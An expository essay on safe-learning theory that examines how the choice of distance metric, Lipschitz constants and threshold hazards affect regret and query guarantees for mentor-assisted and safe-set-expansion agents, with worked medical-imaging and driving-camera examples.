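# Distance metrics and threshold hazards in guarantees against catastrophe

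## How similarity between situations can support a guarantee against catastrophe

Safe learning is the part of machine learning that deals with systems that must not do serious harm while they learn from experience. Some of its algorithms come with a proof that disaster will be rare under stated assumptions. One of these assumptions is usually that if an action is safe in one situation, it is almost as safe in a similar one. The proof's value then depends on how the distance between situations is measured, and on whether danger really grows gradually with that distance.

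In this literature, a catastrophe is an error of any size that the learner cannot later repair. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) count a serious medical error or a robotic vehicle crash as a catastrophe, alongside bioterrorism and the loss of control over AI systems.

### Why trial and error fails

Learning algorithms with performance guarantees typically try every behaviour often enough to find out which ones work. This is harmless as long as good results later can make up for bad ones now. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2026) gives an example, called "Heaven or Hell", in which a mistake is permanent. One action leads to high reward forever, and the only other action leads to low reward forever. An agent that has tried neither cannot tell them apart, and it cannot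 undo its choice after trying one, so no algorithm can guarantee a good outcome.

Most theoretical work relies on assumptions that avoid the problem. Some papers assume that the agent is reset to its starting point at intervals, or that it can always return to any earlier state. Others judge the agent only by how well it acts from its current state, so an agent in Hell does well because every action there is equally good. A smaller body of work gives the agent knowledge in advance, such as a safe policy (a rule that picks an action for each situation).

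The remaining option is to ask for help. In the two papers by Plaut and his co-authors, the agent has a mentor, a supervisor who on request shows the action they would take in the present situation. A human doctor might be the mentor for an AI surgeon. But an agent that asks at every step saves its mentor no work, and in the real world exactly the same situation hardly ever comes up twice. The mentor's answer about one patient therefore helps with another only if the two patients are similar. Earlier authors handled this problem with Bayesian inference over possible environments, which is intractable in complex settings, or with a finite list of situations that the agent could ask about one by one. Plaut and his co-authors instead use a measure of the distance between situations.

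### Distance, Lipschitz continuity and regret

A metric is a rule that gives a distance between any two situations. The distance is the same in both directions, is zero only for identical situations, and is never longer than a detour through a third situation (the triangle inequality). For example, if two X-rays differ only in the size of a spot, 3 mm on one and 3.1 mm on the other, the distance between them in spot size is 0.1 mm. With more features, a list of n numbers represents each situation, and both papers use the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between lists.

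A function is Lipschitz continuous if, for some fixed number L, its values at any two inputs differ by at most L times the distance between those inputs. For example, if the height of a footpath changes by at most 20 cm per metre walked, L is 0.2, and two points 3 m apart differ in height by at most 60 cm. A path with a sheer drop has no such L, because the height changes by the full drop between points that are almost no distance apart.

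Regret is how far the agent falls short of some reference, here the mentor. If the mentor would collect 100 points over a run and the agent collects 93, the regret is 7. The usual aim is sublinear regret, meaning that the total may grow but the average per step goes to zero. For example, if total regret equals the square root of the number of steps, it is 100 after 10,000 steps and 1,000 after a million, so the average falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

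That standard is far too lax for catastrophes. If the 0.01 is the probability of irreparable disaster at each step, the chance of getting through 10,000 steps is almost zero.

### Survival as a product

The 2025 model divides time into T steps. At each step the agent sees an input x, which describes its situation, and either takes an action y or asks the mentor. The payoff μ(x, y) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, given that none has happened before. The product of the payoffs is the overall probability of survival, even if the steps are not independent, because each payoff is conditional on survival so far. Even with a payoff of 0.999 at every step, the probability of surviving a thousand steps is about 0.37.

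Plaut and colleagues therefore ask for subconstant regret: the total, and not just the average, must go to zero as T grows. They measure it in two ways. Multiplicative regret is the logarithm of the mentor's survival probability minus the logarithm of the agent's, and additive regret is the sum of the step-by-step differences in payoff. A total that shrinks may look paradoxical, since regret piles up as a run goes on. The comparison, however, is between whole runs of different lengths. The agent knows T at the outset and sets its caution accordingly, so a run of a million steps can carry less total regret than a run of a thousand. (A standard trick removes the need to know T.)

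The guarantee is relative to the mentor, who need not be optimal, so an agent that matches a reckless mentor still meets it. The 2025 paper responds that a high-stakes application should employ a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if there is no such person, perhaps nobody should build the application.

The agent never observes the payoffs. This is realistic: a driver who gets home learns that there was no crash, and learns nothing about whether the odds were one in a hundred or one in a million. All the agent's information comes from the mentor's answers, and what carries an answer from one situation to another is an assumption that the authors call local generalization:

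|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here π is the mentor's policy and ‖x − x′‖ is the distance between the two situations. The first term on the left is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in the present situation x with the action the mentor would take in x. The second is the probability of avoiding it in x with the action the mentor would take in x′. Suppose a radiologist ignores the 3 mm spot and L is 0.02 per millimetre. Ignoring an otherwise identical 3.1 mm spot then lowers the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.002, compared with what the radiologist would have done about the larger spot.

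If the mentor would do the same thing in both situations, the left side is zero and the inequality holds automatically, so it is a restriction only when the mentor would act differently in the two. When the mentor is optimal, the inequality follows from Lipschitz continuity of μ. The input x can be any encoding of the situation as a list of numbers, and the only assumption about the encoding is that a suitable one exists.

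### Propose, compare, then ask or act

The algorithm in the 2026 paper adds a safety check to an ordinary learning algorithm that would do well if catastrophe were impossible.

1. The ordinary algorithm proposes an action for the present situation.
2. The agent looks through its stored situations, but only those in which the mentor took the proposed action, and finds the nearest.
3. If the nearest one is farther away than ε, or there is none, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and stores the situation together with that action.
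4. Otherwise the agent takes the proposed action.

The number ε is the familiarity radius. Under the restriction in step 2, a past case supports only the action the radiologist took in it. Suppose the agent proposes to ignore a spot, and the closest case on file is one in which the radiologist ordered a biopsy. That case doesn't support ignoring the spot, however close it is. If the nearest case in which the radiologist ignored a spot is farther than ε away, the agent asks for help.

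The ordinary algorithm also has to learn, so it queries the mentor at randomly chosen steps, even when the situation is familiar. In one version, it keeps a weight for each candidate policy and, after each of these answers, cuts the weight of the policies that disagreed with the mentor. For the safety check, the agent needs only a distance oracle, a procedure that returns the distance to the nearest relevant stored situation, and does not need to know L.

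The reason why a mistake is cheap takes two lines. If the agent asks, it does what the mentor does and loses nothing. If it acts without asking, then some stored x′ lies within ε, and the mentor's action there, π(x′), is the same as the proposed action y. Local generalization then gives

μ(x, y) = μ(x, π(x′)) ≥ μ(x, π(x)) − L‖x − x′‖ ≥ μ(x, π(x)) − Lε.

So a step on which the agent departs from the mentor lowers the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most Lε. With L at 0.02 per millimetre and a radius ε of half a millimetre, that is 0.01. This bound holds however foolish the proposal is, although an algorithm that makes many foolish proposals will make many mistakes or ask many questions.

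### The bounds and their other assumptions

Total additive regret is then at most Lε times the expected number of mistakes. The ordinary algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and the familiarity check limits the regret from each. Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)), where n is the number of dimensions. The number of mistakes still grows roughly as T^(1/(2n+2)), but the limit on regret per mistake falls faster, so the bound on total regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)).

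With a smaller radius, the agent asks more questions. We can count them by looking at the steps where the agent proposed the right action but found the situation unfamiliar. No two of these situations with the same mentor action can lie within ε of each other, because the first would have made the second familiar. A bounded region can hold only a limited number of points with that spacing, and this limit grows as (1/ε)^n.

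The table shows how each quantity grows with T when everything else is held fixed. The 2025 paper uses a different notation for its threshold, which is converted to a radius here.

| Quantity | 2025 algorithm | 2026 algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity radius | T^(−2/(2n+1)) | T^(−1/(n+1)) |
| Regret in avoiding catastrophe | T^(−1/(2n+1)) log T | T^(−1/(2n+2)) log T |
| Questions to the mentor | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) log T | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
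| Regret in reward, sequential setting | no result | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) log T |

The later algorithm makes fewer queries, but its regret falls slightly more slowly. Both regret bounds are proportional to L. The query bounds also grow with the nth power of the spread of the situations the agent meets.

The strength of this guarantee depends heavily on the number of dimensions, n. Over a million steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, the 2026 paper's bounds come to about 32,000 questions and a regret factor of 0.03 in one dimension. In ten dimensions, they rise to about 534,000 questions and a factor of 0.53, which guarantee very little. The paper describes its bounds as only barely sublinear when n is large, and its algorithm as not ready for practical use.

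The last row of the table gives the main result of the 2026 paper. It applies to Markov decision processes, where the present state and action fix the probabilities of the next state. The agent now has to earn reward as well as survive. Regret compares a run by the mentor with a run by the agent from the same start, so an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven falls further behind in reward at every later step. Local generalization applies to the transitions: the mentor's action from x′, used in x, must lead to nearly the same distribution over next states as the mentor's action for x. The proof splits the regret into a part due to the agent reaching worse states than the mentor and a part due to worse actions in the states it does reach. Low regret in avoiding catastrophe keeps the first part small. To the authors' knowledge, this is the first guarantee of sublinear regret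 for environments with infinitely many states, no resets and errors that the agent cannot undo.

The guarantee needs other assumptions besides similarity. The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's, and the class must be simple enough to learn. A class with finite VC dimension qualifies if the situations are also σ-smooth, meaning that no region comes up with more than 1/σ times its probability under some fixed baseline distribution. The VC dimension is the largest number of situations to which the policies in the class can assign two actions in every possible combination. A class with finite Littlestone dimension, a stricter measure of complexity, qualifies even if an adversary chooses the situations freely. The multiplicative version of the 2026 bound also needs every payoff to stay above some positive floor. Finally, the agent must observe its situation fully and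 compute distances perfectly. The paper likens this to having a perfect detector of out-of-distribution inputs, which are inputs unlike those seen before, and calls that a major open problem.

Plaut and colleagues prove in the 2025 paper that two of these assumptions cannot simply be dropped. If the policy class is unlimited, an algorithm that asks the mentor less and less often is nearly certain to cause catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Their construction divides the interval from 0 to 1 into many sections, each with its own safe action. The agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another, and it has to guess in most of them.

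Dropping local generalization is just as bad, even with a simple policy class and inputs drawn uniformly at random. In one construction, the mentor takes the same action everywhere except in a single small section, where it takes a different one, and the agent doesn't know where that section is. An agent that seldom asks the mentor will probably never ask inside the section. Sooner or later it will take the usual action inside the section or the rare action outside it, and either mistake is fatal.

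### Growing a safe set outward

An older family of methods needs no mentor. The agent starts from a few options that it knows to be safe, measures how safe they are, and gradually expands to nearby options. The prototype is SafeOpt, which Sui and colleagues published in 2015 for tuning a system's parameters without trying a dangerous setting. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, extended it to several safety constraints at once and used it to tune a quadrotor's controller. They explain that the method needs an initial safe set because otherwise no setting would be known to be safe to try first. It also needs a regularity assumption, from which Lipschitz continuity follows, because otherwise one could infer nothing about untried settings.

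SafeOpt can jump to any setting it has certified. A rover has to drive there. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, adapted the idea to agents that move from state to state, in an algorithm called SafeMDP. It models safety as an unknown number attached to each state, which must stay at or above a limit h. From noisy measurements a Gaussian process, a statistical model that supplies an estimate and a margin of error at every point, gives a lower bound l(x′) on safety at each state x′. The algorithm certifies a new state x if, for some x′ already in the safe set,

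l(x′) − L·d(x, x′) ≥ h,

where d is the metric. Suppose the lower bound at a known state is 5, the limit is 3, and safety can fall by at most 0.5 per metre. Every state within 4 metres then qualifies. Before the agent may go there, the algorithm also checks that it can reach the state from the safe set and get back again through certified states. New measurements raise the lower bounds, and the set grows again. Turchetta and his co-authors prove that, with a probability the user can choose, the agent never visits a state below the limit and eventually explores everything it could safely have reached, up to a chosen accuracy.

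In a test on elevation data from Mars, the algorithm guided a simulated rover that fails on slopes above 30°. The rover explored over 80% of the safely reachable ground without an unsafe move, but it soon got stuck under a version that ignored whether it could return. The result is weaker evidence for the expansion rule than it appears, because safety was judged directly from the statistical model's margins of error, and L was used only to decide where further exploration might be useful.

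Turchetta and colleagues state that it is impossible to ensure every visited state is safe without prior knowledge of how safety varies. They give the example of a discontinuous safety function. If safety can drop abruptly between one state and its neighbour, a high measurement at the first doesn't establish a lower bound on safety at the second.

Murali, Deka and Baumann make the same assumption ten years later in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026). They replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of nearby measurements, which is quick to update no matter how much data has been collected. On Martian terrain, their exploration phase finished in 0.79 seconds without a safety violation, compared with 10.73 seconds for a method based on Gaussian processes. The expansion rule and the main step of the safety proof are the same as in SafeMDP.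 True safety at x is at least the true safety at x′ minus L times the distance, which is at least l(x′) minus L times the distance, which is at least h. They present their requirements as milder than those of earlier work because they need only Lipschitz continuity, but they also need to know the constant, and in their grid-world experiment they simply set L to 0.08.

The mentor-based agent never uses the value of L, so a larger L weakens the bound but doesn't change what the agent does. Safe-set expansion, by contrast, uses L in its decision rule, so somebody has to supply a value. If that value is too high, the safe set barely grows, and if it is too low, the algorithm can certify an unsafe state.

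## What the choice of metric changes in the guarantee

The constant L is measured in probability per unit of distance, so it has no value until someone chooses a metric. The dimension n and the diameter, which is the largest distance between any two situations the agent meets, also depend on that choice. Two engineers who use different metrics for the same hazard can both satisfy the theorem and still build agents that behave very differently.

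### Units of distance

Suppose, as before, that L is 0.02 per millimetre and that spots on X-rays differ in size by up to 30 mm. In centimetres, L is 0.2 and the diameter is 3. Multiplying every distance by c divides L by c and multiplies the diameter by c, so only their product, here 0.6, doesn't depend on the unit. Under local generalization, this product is the most the agent can lose by using the mentor's answer from the least similar case on file. If the product were 50, the inequality would restrict nothing for cases more than a fiftieth of the diameter apart, because two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1.

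The familiarity radius ε does not adjust to the unit of measurement. In 2026, Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)), a number with no unit: 0.01 for a million steps in two dimensions. Suppose the two dimensions are the width and height of a spot. If the designers record them in millimetres, the agent asks the mentor unless a relevant stored case lies within 0.01 mm. If they record them in centimetres, a case within 0.1 mm is enough. The limit on the loss from one mistake, Lε, then rises from 0.0002 to 0.002. The part of the query bound that comes from unfamiliar situations, which is proportional to (diameter/ε)^n, falls by a factor of 100.

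The theorem holds in both units, since changing the unit alters only constant factors, not the exponents of T. But in any real run, T is finite and the constants determine how often the agent asks. One fix would be to set ε to the diameter times T^(−1/(n+1)). L then appears in the regret bound only multiplied by the diameter, and the diameter drops out of the query bound. This requires knowing the diameter in advance, though, and one attraction of the algorithm is that it works in environments of unknown size.

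A small product does not protect the agent by itself. In the worst case that Plaut and colleagues constructed in 2025 for an unlimited policy class, situations lie between 0 and 1 and L can be 1, so the product is only 1. Suppose the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. The construction then has about 31,600 sections, and a wrong action lowers the chance of survival at that step by about 8 in a million on average. But the agent guesses wrongly about half the time, and half a million such errors leave it with roughly 2% of the mentor's chance of survival.

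### Features on different scales

Units matter more when the metric combines different kinds of features. Suppose the agent compares patients by spot size and age, and the present patient is 60 and has a 5 mm spot. The agent has records of a 61-year-old with a 5 mm spot and a 60-year-old with a 7 mm spot, and the mentor ignored both spots. With size in millimetres, the distances are 1 and 2, so the 61-year-old is nearest. With size in centimetres, the second distance shrinks to 0.2, so the 60-year-old is nearest. If the agent proposes to ignore the new spot and the radius ε is 0.5, it asks the mentor when size is in millimetres, but acts on the 7 mm case without asking when size is in centimetres. Adjusting the radius can't undo the effect of changing units, because the order of the distances has changed.

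The natural weights are the ones that reflect risk. *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal, 2013) studies agents that repeatedly choose among many options and see only the payoff of the option they chose. It starts from a list of constraints, each of which limits how much the payoffs of two options can differ. It defines the distance between two options as the smallest total of these limits along any chain that links them, so the metric summarizes beliefs about payoffs. This distance obeys the triangle inequality, and the payoff is Lipschitz with L equal to 1.

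For the X-rays, a millimetre of spot size might count as 0.02 and a year of age as 0.001. A radius of 0.01 would then mean a loss of at most 0.01 in the probability of avoiding catastrophe, whatever the features. This scaling makes the choice of units irrelevant, but designers can use it only if they already know how fast the risk changes with each feature. Kleinberg and his co-authors assume that the algorithm receives the metric as an input. The mentor-based agent is meant to work without being given L, but a designer who has to weigh millimetres against years needs much the same knowledge.

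### Dimension and the length of a run

Adding a feature to the encoding never shortens Euclidean distances, so if local generalization held before with some L, it still holds with the same L, and perhaps with a smaller one. Leaving out a feature is riskier, because two situations that differ only in that feature then have the same encoding. If the mentor would act differently in them and the difference matters, no L is large enough. This is a reason to include every feature that might be relevant.

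The guarantee therefore needs a larger n to be informative. A difference between probabilities can't exceed 1, so a bound on it is informative only when it is below 1. The table uses the 2026 formula for ε, with L set to 10. The third column gives the number of steps after which Lε falls below 1, and the last column applies the same test to the bound on total regret, without its constants and logarithms.

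| Dimension n | ε for a million steps | Steps until Lε < 1 | Steps until the total bound is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 100 | 10^4 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 10^6 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 10^6 | 10^12 |
| 10 | 0.285 | 10^11 | 10^22 |
| 100 | 0.872 | 10^101 | 10^202 |

The entries in the third column are L^(n+1), and those in the last are L^(2n+2). An agent that makes one decision per second needs about 17 minutes to reach 1,000 steps and about 3,200 years to reach 10^11. Even the two-dimensional entry in the last column is optimistic, because with the logarithm included and the other constants set to 1, the total bound falls below 1 only after about 2 × 10^15 steps.

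The right n can be smaller than the number of coordinates. Kleinberg and his co-authors use the covering dimension, the smallest d such that, for every δ, about (1/δ)^d sets of diameter δ can cover the space. A square has covering dimension 2, but a curve drawn on it has covering dimension 1, even though each point on the curve still needs two coordinates. If a hundred measurements of a patient vary along only three independent directions, the agent needs about as many questions as in three dimensions. The proof that mistakes do little harm does not involve n, and counting the questions requires only a limit on how many situations can lie far apart. The designers would still have to know the lower dimension, because ε depends on it.

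These two steps don't need the triangle inequality either. Kleinberg and colleagues report that their main algorithm works even with a similarity function that violates it. But the guarantee requires that short distances mean small differences in risk.

### Running without L

Because the mentor-based algorithm runs without L, the table doesn't show when its guarantee becomes informative. With two dimensions and L equal to 10, Lε falls below 1 after 1,000 steps. With L equal to 1,000, this takes a billion steps, although the agent behaves the same way in both cases.

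The agent cannot tell from its own records how steep the hazard is. It never sees payoffs, so its situations and actions have the same distribution whatever the payoff function is. Plaut and colleagues use this fact to show that one run satisfies the bound for every admissible payoff function at once. For the same reason, a run under a nearly flat hazard and a run under a very steep one can leave identical records, as long as the mentor acts the same way in both.

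Even if the payoffs could be observed, certifying the worst case could take a very large number of observations. *Instance-Dependent Bounds for Zeroth-order Lipschitz Optimization with Error Certificates* (Bachoc, Cesari and Gerchinovitz, 2021) considers an algorithm that searches for the maximum of an unknown function and must also state a valid limit on its own error. Its intended uses include safety-critical ones, such as finding the worst-case value of a quantity that measures nuclear hazard. If the function is constant, the first evaluation finds the maximum. But the algorithm needs about (L/ε)^d evaluations in d dimensions to certify this to within ε, where L is a known upper limit on how steeply the function can change, because the function could rise between the points it has tried. With L equal to 10 and an accuracy of 0.1, that is about 10,000 evaluations in two dimensions and a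 million in three. The certificate requires a known limit on steepness, and the paper's lower bound suggests that no certified algorithm can adapt to an unknown one.

L can be estimated from data under stronger assumptions. The algorithm in *Lipschitz Bandits without the Lipschitz Constant* (Bubeck, Stoltz and Yu, 2011) first explores the whole space evenly, then compares average payoffs in neighbouring cells. With m cells along each dimension and exact averages, the estimate lies between L − 7M/m and L, where M limits the second derivatives of the payoff (how abruptly its slope can change). If M is 10 and m is 70, the estimate is at most 1 too low. It is never too high, but a safety guarantee needs an estimate that is never too low. A cliff narrower than a cell also makes M enormous and the estimate useless. Finally, the method requires exploring the whole space, which an agent facing catastrophe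 has to avoid.

Another way is to try several values of L and keep the one that works best. Ortner and Ryabko (2013) describe this in *Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, for an agent whose algorithm takes L as an input. In one dimension, it raises the exponent of T in their regret bound from 3/4 to 4/5. Over a million steps, that increases the bound from about 32,000 to about 63,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. They note that their algorithm has no guarantees while it runs with wrong values. Their agent can recover from such a period because no error in their setting is permanent.

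An agent without a mentor has to know L. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) gives the agent an existing policy that works well in familiar situations. At each step, the agent either follows the policy or abstains. Abstaining earns zero, while following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The origin represents a fully familiar situation, and distance from it measures unfamiliarity. The agent always abstains beyond a radius of ln T. Inside that radius, it divides the space into small cubes and follows the policy in each cube until the results there show that doing so is harmful. The test for harm includes L, and the paper lists this as a limitation.

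Here a change of unit changes how much damage the agent risks. For a million steps, ln T is 13.8, so the region has a radius of 13.8 mm if the designers work in millimetres and 138 mm if they work in centimetres. If the reward can fall by 0.5 per millimetre, it can fall by about 7 between the origin and the edge of the smaller region, and by about 69 in the larger one.

High dimension is even more harmful in this method. With ten dimensions and a million steps, the region contains more than 10^16 cubes. If the situations are well spread out, the agent almost never enters the same cube twice. Since it follows the policy in any cube where it has no evidence against doing so, it would follow the policy nearly everywhere inside the radius. Liaw and Plaut describe their bound as most meaningful in low dimensions.

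### Power metrics and the discrete metric

A hazard that is too steep to be Lipschitz under one metric can be Lipschitz under another. The square root function, for example, rises by 0.01 between 0 and 0.0001, which is a hundred times the distance, and by 0.001 between 0 and 0.000001, which is a thousand times the distance. This ratio grows without limit near 0, so no constant L can bound it. But the function satisfies the weaker Hölder condition, which requires that its values at two inputs differ by at most L times d^α, where d is the distance and α is a number between 0 and 1. For the square root, α is 1/2 and L is 1, so the function is Lipschitz when d^(1/2) is used as the metric.

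For any such α, d^α is itself a metric. The triangle inequality still holds because (a + b)^α ≤ a^α + b^α. Every Hölder function with exponent α is Lipschitz under d^α with the same L, so the proofs apply to it unchanged.

The drawback of the new metric is that it raises the dimension from n to n/α. A radius of ε under the new metric corresponds to a radius of ε^(1/α) under the old one, which is much smaller when ε is small, so it takes about (1/ε)^(n/α) regions of that size to fill an n-dimensional space. The regret bound of Ortner and Ryabko fits this pattern. Its exponent is (2d+1)/(2d+2) for Lipschitz problems in d dimensions and (2d+α)/(2d+2α) for Hölder problems, and replacing d by d/α in the first gives the second.

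This table follows a single feature that ranges from 0 to 1, for a million steps.

| α | Dimension | ε under d^α | Same radius in ordinary distance | Intervals of that length needed to cover the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.285 | 0.0000035 | 285,000 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.872 | 0.0000011 | 872,000 |

In the last row, the agent might have to ask on almost nine steps in ten, and a mistake could still cause a loss of 0.87 times L. The weaker guarantee is not just an artefact of one proof. Kleinberg and his co-authors cite matching upper and lower bounds for the choice among options on this same range. Under the metric d^(1/k), for any whole number k, the best possible regret grows as T^((k+1)/(k+2)), ignoring logarithmic factors. The hard cases have payoffs that are flat at some scales and very steep at much smaller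 ones, which makes a good option hard to find.

As α approaches 0, d^α approaches the discrete metric, in which any two different situations are at distance 1, however close they were under d. Every function with values between 0 and 1 is Lipschitz in this metric with L = 1, and every hazard satisfies local generalization. But a stored case then gives no information about any other situation. If ε is below 1, the agent recognizes only situations identical to stored ones, so it asks the mentor practically every time. If ε is 1 or more, one stored case is enough to make every situation familiar, and the bound allows catastrophe with probability 1.

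A hazard that jumps is not Hölder continuous for any α above 0, because its value changes by a fixed amount over arbitrarily short distances. Of these metrics, only the discrete one allows such a hazard.

### The 3 mm spot

Plaut and colleagues raise the objection about jumps themselves, in both papers. They grant that if the risk rises abruptly for any spot over 3 mm, local generalization may fail under a naive encoding that treats size as a single dimension. They reply that under a more nuanced encoding, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot would not be similar. They add that the agent needs only a distance oracle, which they consider easier to obtain than the encoding itself.

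The first half of the reply is easy to carry out when the threshold is known. Suppose the probability of avoiding catastrophe drops by 0.5 when the agent ignores a spot just over the limit, and L stays at 0.02 per millimetre. Adding a second coordinate that is 0 for spots up to 3 mm and 25 for larger ones puts a spot just over the limit slightly more than 25 mm from one just under it. Since 0.02 times 25 is 0.5, the inequality holds. When the agent first encounters a 3.1 mm spot and proposes to ignore it, no case on the safe side of the limit is close to it, so the agent asks.

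The extra coordinate makes learning only slightly harder, because the encoded situations now lie on two separate line segments, which have covering dimension 1, like the single segment before. Ortner and Ryabko similarly observe that their own algorithm can handle finitely many jumps if the learner knows where they are, because it can divide the space so that no cell contains one.

The encoding passes the test only if its designers knew where the danger begins, and in that case they have already done much of the work that the mentor was supposed to do. If they put the boundary at 3.5 mm, a 3.1 mm spot is again 0.1 mm from a spot that the mentor ignored, and an agent with a radius of half a millimetre ignores it too.

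### An encoding that suits every hazard

The reply can be pushed further. The requirement that some suitable encoding exists is so weak that every hazard meets it.

Any encoding satisfies local generalization with L equal to 1 once we append a coordinate that records the mentor's action as a number, such as 0 for ignoring the spot and 1 for ordering a biopsy. (With more actions, any distinct whole numbers will do.) If the mentor would do the same thing in two situations, the left side of the inequality is zero. If the mentor would do different things, the situations are at least 1 apart in the new coordinate, and the left side is at most 1 because it is a difference between two probabilities. This argument doesn't depend on the hazard, which may jump at 3 mm, at a thousand different sizes or in no pattern at all.

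The same coordinate also solves a problem unrelated to jumps in risk. Deriving local generalization from a Lipschitz payoff requires an optimal mentor and doubles the constant from L to 2L. The proof by Plaut and colleagues moves from x to x′, where the mentor's action is at least as good as any other, and then back to x, losing at most L times the distance each way. This argument fails if the mentor is not optimal. For example, one action could be perfectly safe everywhere and another could have a 50% chance of catastrophe everywhere, with the mentor switching from the first to the second at some point. Each action's payoff is constant, but using the mentor's action from just across the switch changes the probability of catastrophe by 0.5 over almost no distance. So L depends on the mentor as well as on the metric and the hazard.

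The problem with the encoding is that it lets the agent use the distance oracle to check whether a proposed action is right. With a radius of 0.5, all the original coordinates can be shrunk until together they always add less than 0.5 to a distance. The result is still a metric, since different situations remain some distance apart. Once the mentor has demonstrated an action somewhere, the nearest stored case with that action is within the radius if the mentor would take that action now, and at least 1 away if not. After the mentor has shown each action once, the agent could query the oracle about every possible action and take the one within the radius. It would match the mentor perfectly and never need to ask the mentor again.

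The construction with one hidden section, which defeats agents without local generalization, shows how much the encoding matters. With 1,000 questions in a million steps, there are about 31,600 sections, so the chance that the agent never asks in the hidden one is about 97%. About 32 of the million situations fall inside it. If the encoding includes the mentor's action, local generalization holds even here, with L equal to 1, and the oracle returns a large distance as soon as the agent proposes the usual action in the hidden section. The hazard and the mentor are unchanged, but the problem is now easy because the oracle supplies the fact the agent was missing, that the usual action is wrong there.

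So we can't use the existence of a suitable encoding to tell which hazards an agent can handle. Local generalization is a substantive assumption only if the agent can compute the distance without already knowing the right action. Once we specify such a distance, the inequality becomes a factual claim about the hazard and the mentor, and it may be false.

### How exact the distances must be

Plaut and colleagues call the oracle's task of detecting unfamiliar situations far from trivial, and in 2025 they wrote that without this ability the practicality of their algorithm would be fundamentally limited. Out-of-distribution detection is the obvious way to do this, but they leave open whether the standard methods measure distance in a metric that satisfies local generalization. In the later paper, they list the need for perfect distances as a limitation and suggest a more realistic model of detection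 or a less strict version of local generalization as future work.

They reasonably call the oracle a smaller demand than a full encoding. The agent only has to know whether the nearest relevant case lies within ε, so errors about distant cases do no harm. Some errors about near cases are tolerable too. Overestimated distances make the agent ask unnecessary questions but add no risk. If the oracle underestimates distances by a constant factor, say by reporting half the true value, a case it places at ε may really be at 2ε. The regret bound then doubles, but it still goes to zero as T grows.

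A fixed error is worse. Suppose the oracle can report a distance too short by 0.01, however small the true distance is, as a sensor of limited resolution might. Take two dimensions and L equal to 10, and ignore constants and logarithms. For a million steps, ε is 0.01 and the agent makes about 10 mistakes, so the bound on total regret is 1 with a perfect oracle and 2 with the faulty one. For 10^12 steps, ε is 0.0001 and the agent makes about 100 mistakes. The bound falls to 0.1 with the perfect oracle but rises to about 10 with the faulty one, because each mistake can add 0.1 to the regret however small the agent makes its radius.

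## Distance between raw observations

The simplest distance oracle compares the agent's raw observations directly, such as the pixels of two photographs, two lists of sensor readings or two pieces of text, so nobody has to design an encoding or train a network. But it gives every pixel or character the same weight, whether or not any risk depends on it. Harmless changes can therefore produce large distances and needless requests for help, while a change that makes the old action fatal can produce a tiny distance.

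### A brighter street and a distant pedestrian

Suppose a car's camera takes greyscale pictures of 100 by 100 pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The distance between two pictures is the square root of the sum of the squared differences over all 10,000 pixels. If the sun comes out and every pixel becomes 0.1 brighter, the distance is √(10,000 × 0.1²) = 10. If a pedestrian steps into the road and changes 36 pixels by 0.5 each, the distance is √(36 × 0.5²) = 3.

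| Change in the picture | Pixels affected | Change per pixel | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole street gets brighter | 10,000 | 0.1 | 10 |
| The camera shifts by one pixel, in front of a black-and-white fence with slats one pixel wide | 1,000 | 1 | 32 |
| Random sensor noise (standard deviation 0.02 in each picture) | 10,000 | about 0.028 | 2.8 |
| A pedestrian appears | 36 | 0.5 | 3 |
| A pedestrian appears twice as far away | 9 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

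The agent has a stored picture of the empty street, where the mentor drove on, and it now proposes to drive on. With a familiarity radius of 5, it asks the mentor when the street is sunny but drives on towards the pedestrian without asking. With a radius just under 1.5, it asks even when the pedestrian is distant, but sensor noise alone then makes every picture unfamiliar, so it asks at every step.

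A radius of 3 could work for a fixed camera in constant light, because noise alone gives a distance of 2.8, and noise and the distant pedestrian together give about 3.2. But a brightness change of only 0.015 also raises the distance to about 3.2. More pixels don't help, because at 1,000 by 1,000 pixels the brightness change and the pedestrian both produce distances ten times as large, so their order stays the same.

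The radius formula in the 2026 paper by Plaut and colleagues gives 0.9986 for a million steps if n is the number of pixels. Lowering the radius to 0.5 would take about 10^3,011 steps. If driving on instead of braking for the nearer pedestrian lowers the probability of avoiding catastrophe by 0.5, the constant L must be at least 0.5/3, or about 0.17. Local generalization then allows a difference of 1.7 between the dull street and the sunny one, which is no restriction because probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

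The order changes if the distance is the largest difference at any single pixel, which is 0.1 for the sunshine and 0.5 for the pedestrian. But a glint on a wet road or one faulty pixel then counts for as much as a pedestrian, and someone in dark clothes at night may count for less than a passing cloud.

### Evidence on image distances

Pixel distance is also a poor match for human judgements of similarity. Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik (2026), in *JLD*, compared measures of image difference with ratings from human viewers. For one photograph, they identified ten kinds of distortion with nearly the same root-mean-square pixel error, about 8% of the full range. On a scale from 1 to 5, where higher means less visible damage, viewers rated a brightened version 4.4 and a blurred version 1.2.

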